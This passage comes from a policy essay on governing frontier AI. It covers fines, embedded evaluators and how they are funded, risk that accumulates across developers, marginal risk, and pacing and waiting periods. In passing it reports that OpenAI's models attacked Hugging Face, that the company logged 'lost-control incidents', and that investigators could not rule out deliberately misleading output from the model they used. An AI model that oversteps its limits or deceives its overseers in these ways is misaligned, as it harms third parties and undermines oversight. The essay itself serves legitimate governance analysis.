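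The true gain could be larger than in the table, because customers who choose a model early may stay for years. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum fine, and political pressure could push fines lower still. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. On the other hand, a fine also brings bad publicity and can help victims who sue.

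Withdrawal can cost a company more than any fine. Suppose the larger company earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU, and half of that comes from the new model. The model then earns $2.5 billion a year there, so a three-month withdrawal would cost $625 million. The company would also lose customers to rivals. But European hospitals and businesses would lose the model too, and officials may hesitate to remove it if people depend on it. The threat is most believable soon after release, before customers have built much around the model. Withdrawing a model with downloadable weights has little effect at any point.

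### Outside audits

Regulators with few staff can rely on outside auditors, as financial regulators do. In September 2026 California passed two laws about who may do this work. SB 813 sets criteria for approving independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws.

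Neither law fills the main gap in SB 53, which still does not require developers to hire an auditor. Outside organisations did much of the research into the 2026 incidents, but only because OpenAI chose to let them in, as Mission Local points out, and a developer with more to hide could have refused.

### Evaluators inside the company

The European Commission's *Call for participants*, for an AI Office workshop in January 2027, describes embedded evaluators as qualified independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Such evaluators might have learned about OpenAI's July experiment, whereas an outsider remotely testing a finished model would have learned nothing about it.

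California's AB 1 would write such evaluators into law. Mowshowitz summarises the bill as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement", and notes that the attorney general is a co-sponsor. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes independent auditors stationed inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

The AI Office's workshop will discuss how much evaluators should see, including models that only staff use, training data, monitoring systems and incident records. Incident records look like the best place to start. Without running any tests, an evaluator with access to OpenAI's list of lost-control incidents could have compared it with what the company told regulators. Full access to model weights would reveal more but carry a greater security risk.

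Evaluators also need to be free to report what they find. The AI Office asks when a developer may redact or delay a published report, and for how long. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a report on an unfixed security flaw could help attackers. Developers have much less reason to control what evaluators tell the regulator. Anthropic had a veto over METR's review of its risk report and did not use it, but a legal scheme shouldn't depend on developers making that choice.

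### Who pays the evaluators

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows how hard it can be for investigators to be independent of the developer they are investigating, in this case OpenAI. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigation took six days instead of the planned two. The investigators' main tool was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used to read more than 70,000 messages from about 1,200 agents, although a version of that model had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that the model's output was deliberately misleading.

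This doesn't mean METR's findings were wrong, and without OpenAI's help there might have been no inquiry. But an organisation that needs a company's goodwill for its next investigation has a reason to be gentle in this one. The AI Office plans to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says they should be free from a developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. An evaluator that relied on free credits from the company it was investigating might score badly.

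The cost is manageable. If OpenAI's 80 incidents each needed an inquiry as expensive as METR's, the computing would cost about $32 million, or 0.16% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Most of the incidents were probably much simpler. It would be better for developers to pay a fee to the regulator, which would then choose and pay the evaluators. The regulator could also give the evaluators a different company's model to read the logs with, or a downloadable model running on its own computers.

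In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different system in which auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. Repeating an evaluation of a frontier model is harder than repeating a smoke measurement, but random assignment and fixed fees from a central fund would be easy to copy.

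### Too few qualified people

More money will not quickly solve the shortage of evaluators. Christoph describes the AI Office's unit as small and the pool of independent evaluators who could assess a frontier model as "thinner still". Experts from 19 of the 20 organisations the AI Office selected attended its July workshop on evaluators' qualifications. Many of those experts could earn more at the companies they would be assessing.

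Evaluators also change jobs. Three people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, the report by Ziosi and co-authors about implementing SB 53, have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services, respectively. Such moves are normal in a small field and spread useful knowledge, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year may be reluctant to embarrass it.

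The AI Office is considering rotating evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods to protect their independence, but these measures would worsen the shortage of evaluators. Suppose ten developers each host five evaluators, who serve for one year and then must spend two years away from embedded work. Filling those 50 posts would take 150 qualified people, about four times the size of the AI Office's safety team in July. Regulators could start with the three or four developers that have the most capable models, which would require 45 to 60 people, and train more before extending the scheme to the rest.

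## Risks that no single developer controls

Even if evaluators embedded in ten developers reported that every developer was careful, the public could still face more risk than it would accept. Some harms occur only when several companies contribute to them. Others can come from a single company, but the risk adds up across many companies, and nobody is in charge of the total.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for its results. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is in charge, because this can punish someone who could not have changed the outcome. He also rejected blaming the whole group, because this makes it easy for each member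 to escape blame. He preferred to examine what each official did and what they could have known.

When competing companies are involved, that examination may find nobody at fault. Suppose the stranger in the hospital case splits his work among three developers' models. One model writes a polite email to hospital staff, another fixes a bug in a program that encrypts files, and a third explains how hospital networks are usually laid out. Each developer did its duty by taking the usual precautions, but each saw only its own part of the attack, and the hospital still lost its network.

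No developer knew enough to stop the attack alone, so it does not help here to give each task to whoever has the information and ability to do it, as the World Internet Conference also recommends. The three developers might have stopped it together. A law could therefore require developers to share reports of suspicious accounts, and a company that withheld one would be in breach. Sharing these reports would reduce privacy somewhat, since many suspicious accounts will belong to innocent people.

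### Ten small risks

Risks also add up across companies that operate independently. Suppose ten developers each have a 1-in-5,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, the most the British limit for chemical plants would allow. The chance that all ten avoid one in a given year is 0.9998¹⁰, or about 99.8%, which leaves about a 1-in-500 chance of at least one disaster. Over a decade, that chance rises to 1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰, or about 2%.

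This assumes that the disasters are independent. If all ten developers rely on the same monitoring method and attackers find a way around it, several could fail in the same year. The average would still be one disaster every 500 years, but the chance of a year with at least one disaster would be lower and the worst years would be worse.

To keep the combined risk from ten developers at about 1 in 5,000, each would have to stay below 1 in 50,000. An eleventh developer at that level would push the total over the limit, even if the first ten changed nothing. A developer can't work out its fair share of the risk by itself, because that share depends on how many other developers there are.

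### Marginal risk

Developers often consider a new model's marginal risk, which is the expected harm in a world with the model minus the expected harm in an otherwise identical world without it. The second world still contains every rival model and tool that people could use instead.

Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single decision, since blocking information that anyone can find in a library protects nobody. It works badly as a limit. Suppose the world can expect one AI-assisted disaster every 1,000 years, and a rule lets each new model increase that rate by up to 10%. If every model uses its full allowance, the result is:

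| Models released | Expected disasters per year | Average time between disasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| 10 | 0.0026 | 386 years |
| 25 | 0.011 | 92 years |
| 50 | 0.12 | 9 years |

Every release passed the test, yet the expected number of disasters grew more than a hundredfold. The rule would never stop that growth, because each release raises the baseline the next developer measures against. A fixed allowance per model, such as 0.0001 disasters a year, would slow the growth but not cap it.

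Another problem arises when two models are equally capable. Suppose either model alone would cause 15 extra injuries a year, and both together would cause no more than one would. Once both are on sale, each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would prevent no injuries, so each model's marginal risk is zero even though the two together cause 15 injuries a year.

A fixed baseline avoids both problems. Examples include OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biological weapons and the "baseline without generative AI" in a Google DeepMind threshold quoted by METR. If the rule in the table also barred any model that raised the total above twice its original level, it would block the eighth release. Meta's "uniquely" test is much closer to marginal risk. SB 53 has a partial safeguard, because its exclusion for information available elsewhere doesn't apply when the other source is another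 general-purpose model.

A fixed baseline becomes less realistic with time. If novices can already learn to make a known pathogen from a downloadable model, blocking the same information in another model protects few people and hinders biology students. It seems best to use a fixed baseline to judge whether AI as a whole has become too dangerous, and marginal risk to judge which restrictions would still help.

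The EU's Code of Practice limits comparisons in a different way. A signatory can skip some work, including outside evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model already on the market. The reference model must generally have been through a full risk assessment, and the signatory must know enough about how it works. In practice, the reference model will usually be one of the signatory's own, so a signatory can rarely use a rival's reckless release to justify doing less.

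### If the rival is less careful

A developer can argue that its restraint may only move the risk elsewhere. Suppose Tarn's model leads to one serious injury a year among its million users, and a rival's model would lead to three among the same number. If Tarn withdraws its model and everyone switches to the rival's, injuries rise from one to three. If only 200,000 people switch, injuries fall to 0.6. Withdrawal reduces injuries in this example only if fewer than a third of users switch, and attackers are probably more willing than ordinary customers to look for a substitute.

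The reply gives a careful company a good reason to stay in the market, but not to become less careful. Any developer can also make the same argument, and if ten developers each stay because they believe they are the most careful, at least nine of them are wrong.

Precautions also take time and computing power. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI wrote after its models attacked Hugging Face, estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. OpenAI had also paused one stage of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. A rival that did none of this could have used the time and the chips to catch up.

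Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that competition can also promote safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company's good practices put pressure on its rivals. When recruits join because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company at the front also induces others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and considers Anthropic's own practices woefully inadequate as a "top". Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. The pressure he describes also seems likely to work better for practices that job candidates can see, such as published risk reports, than for costly monitoring inside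 a data centre.

### Promises that depend on other companies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework normally bars release of a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. But it explicitly provides that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still applying that version of the framework in September 2026.

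The public announcement is a protection, because other companies could loosen their rules quietly. The weakness is that the clause tests only how much risk OpenAI's change would add to the risk that already exists. If OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a model that blocks 50%, OpenAI could drop to 60% and remain more protective. It might argue that attackers would have used the rival's model anyway. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful company would largely determine everyone's safeguards. The clause would be easier to defend if it also required OpenAI to return to its old standard once the rival's model was fixed or withdrawn.

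Relaxing this internal policy would not excuse OpenAI from following its Frontier Governance Framework, which is the one that counts under California law.

Anthropic handled the same problem differently in its 2026 revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. It separated the commitments it would keep whatever its rivals did from the measures it recommended for the whole industry. This is clearer than a conditional promise because outsiders can tell in advance what Anthropic will do alone. But if an important safeguard appears only among the industry recommendations, no developer, including Anthropic, is bound by it until a government requires it.

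### What is left for the state

A state can set limits that apply to every developer, and companies have begun to ask for such limits. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI better. One suggested measure was perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text.

Agreeing on a measurement is hard. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total score of 1.4 (lower is better). One treats the word as a single token and scores 1.4 per token, while the other splits it in two and averages 0.7. The second looks much closer to the limit although it predicts the word no better. Scoring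 per character instead of per token would mostly fix this, but someone would still have to choose a test text that no model had trained on and check the results.

A public body should probably oversee any agreement among developers to hold back products. A company that expects its rivals to cheat has a reason to cheat first, and competitors who make such agreements privately may break competition law. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* accepts part of this argument and proposes combining collective action by developers with government measures that change incentives and help with monitoring.

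The state also has to build defences. If one of ten equally risky developers halves its own risk, total risk falls by 5%. If better hospital software halves the chance that any attack succeeds, total risk falls by 50%, and the software also protects against attacks that use downloaded models, which their developers can no longer control. A stock of vaccines likewise helps whether or not a terrorist used a model, and regardless of which one.

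Developers agree, perhaps too readily, that no single developer controls some risks. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) lists obligations for developers separately from investments to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. OpenAI's October proposals mention insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance, problems that predate frontier models by decades. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI plan also called for government programmes in biodefence and cybersecurity. Hospitals needed better software before frontier models existed, so it is fair for taxpayers to pay for some of it. But where frontier models create the need, a fee on developers would stop them from passing the whole cost to the public.

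### Slowing down

Defences and limits take time to put in place, so some people want governments to control how fast AI improves. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. California's SB 27, which would cap the computing power used for research, is one way to do this.

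In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing frontier development more generally. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could extend the period. The government could also, after a defined administrative process, block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

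Anthropic took two steps on its own. It delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the main training run, until at least January, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated what such measures would achieve if developers kept up the waiting periods throughout the period of rapid progress:

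| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |

The six-week delay achieves so little because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the 2–3 day figure is slightly too low, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than ten to reach six weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. That is longer than the wait, but well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. The two analyses share a model, so their agreement isn't independent evidence, and the model's assumptions about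 how much AI will speed up research are very uncertain.

These numbers show how little one company's delay can do, even if the company is sincere. The delay may still have been useful, since Anthropic could use the six weeks to improve security, and a company that has practised waiting will find it easier to obey a law that requires it.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The suspicion is reasonable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Audits and evaluators also cost a small company proportionally more than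 a large one.

The details of the plan fit the charge of regulatory capture less well. A waiting period for significantly more capable models restricts the leader most and gives others time to catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that complying with regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for the opposite on both points. OpenAI's June plan is more open to the charge, because it would have written the state laws into federal law and then overridden the states. In either case, the remedy is for public officials to write the rules and set the length of the wait, with developers as witnesses.

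### The same problem between countries

One objection to a national speed limit is that it would only shift the risk to developers abroad. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and therefore wants an international agreement. Lifland and colleagues argue that a domestic limit would still slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less to steal. It is therefore reasonable for one country to adopt a limit first, but not to rely on acting alone.

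On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a broader agreement among nations that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

Shared incident reports would help with the problem of many hands, since one country could learn that an attack on its hospitals used models from three other countries. Amodei notes that the US and China have taken steps towards an incident hotline. But countries would have to build much of what the compact needs. The World Internet Conference found that most of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively good institutions but were weaker at evaluating models and verifying developers' claims. The announced topics also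 don't include a common limit on risk or on the speed of development. Unless negotiators add one, the combined risk could grow even if every country complied with the compact.
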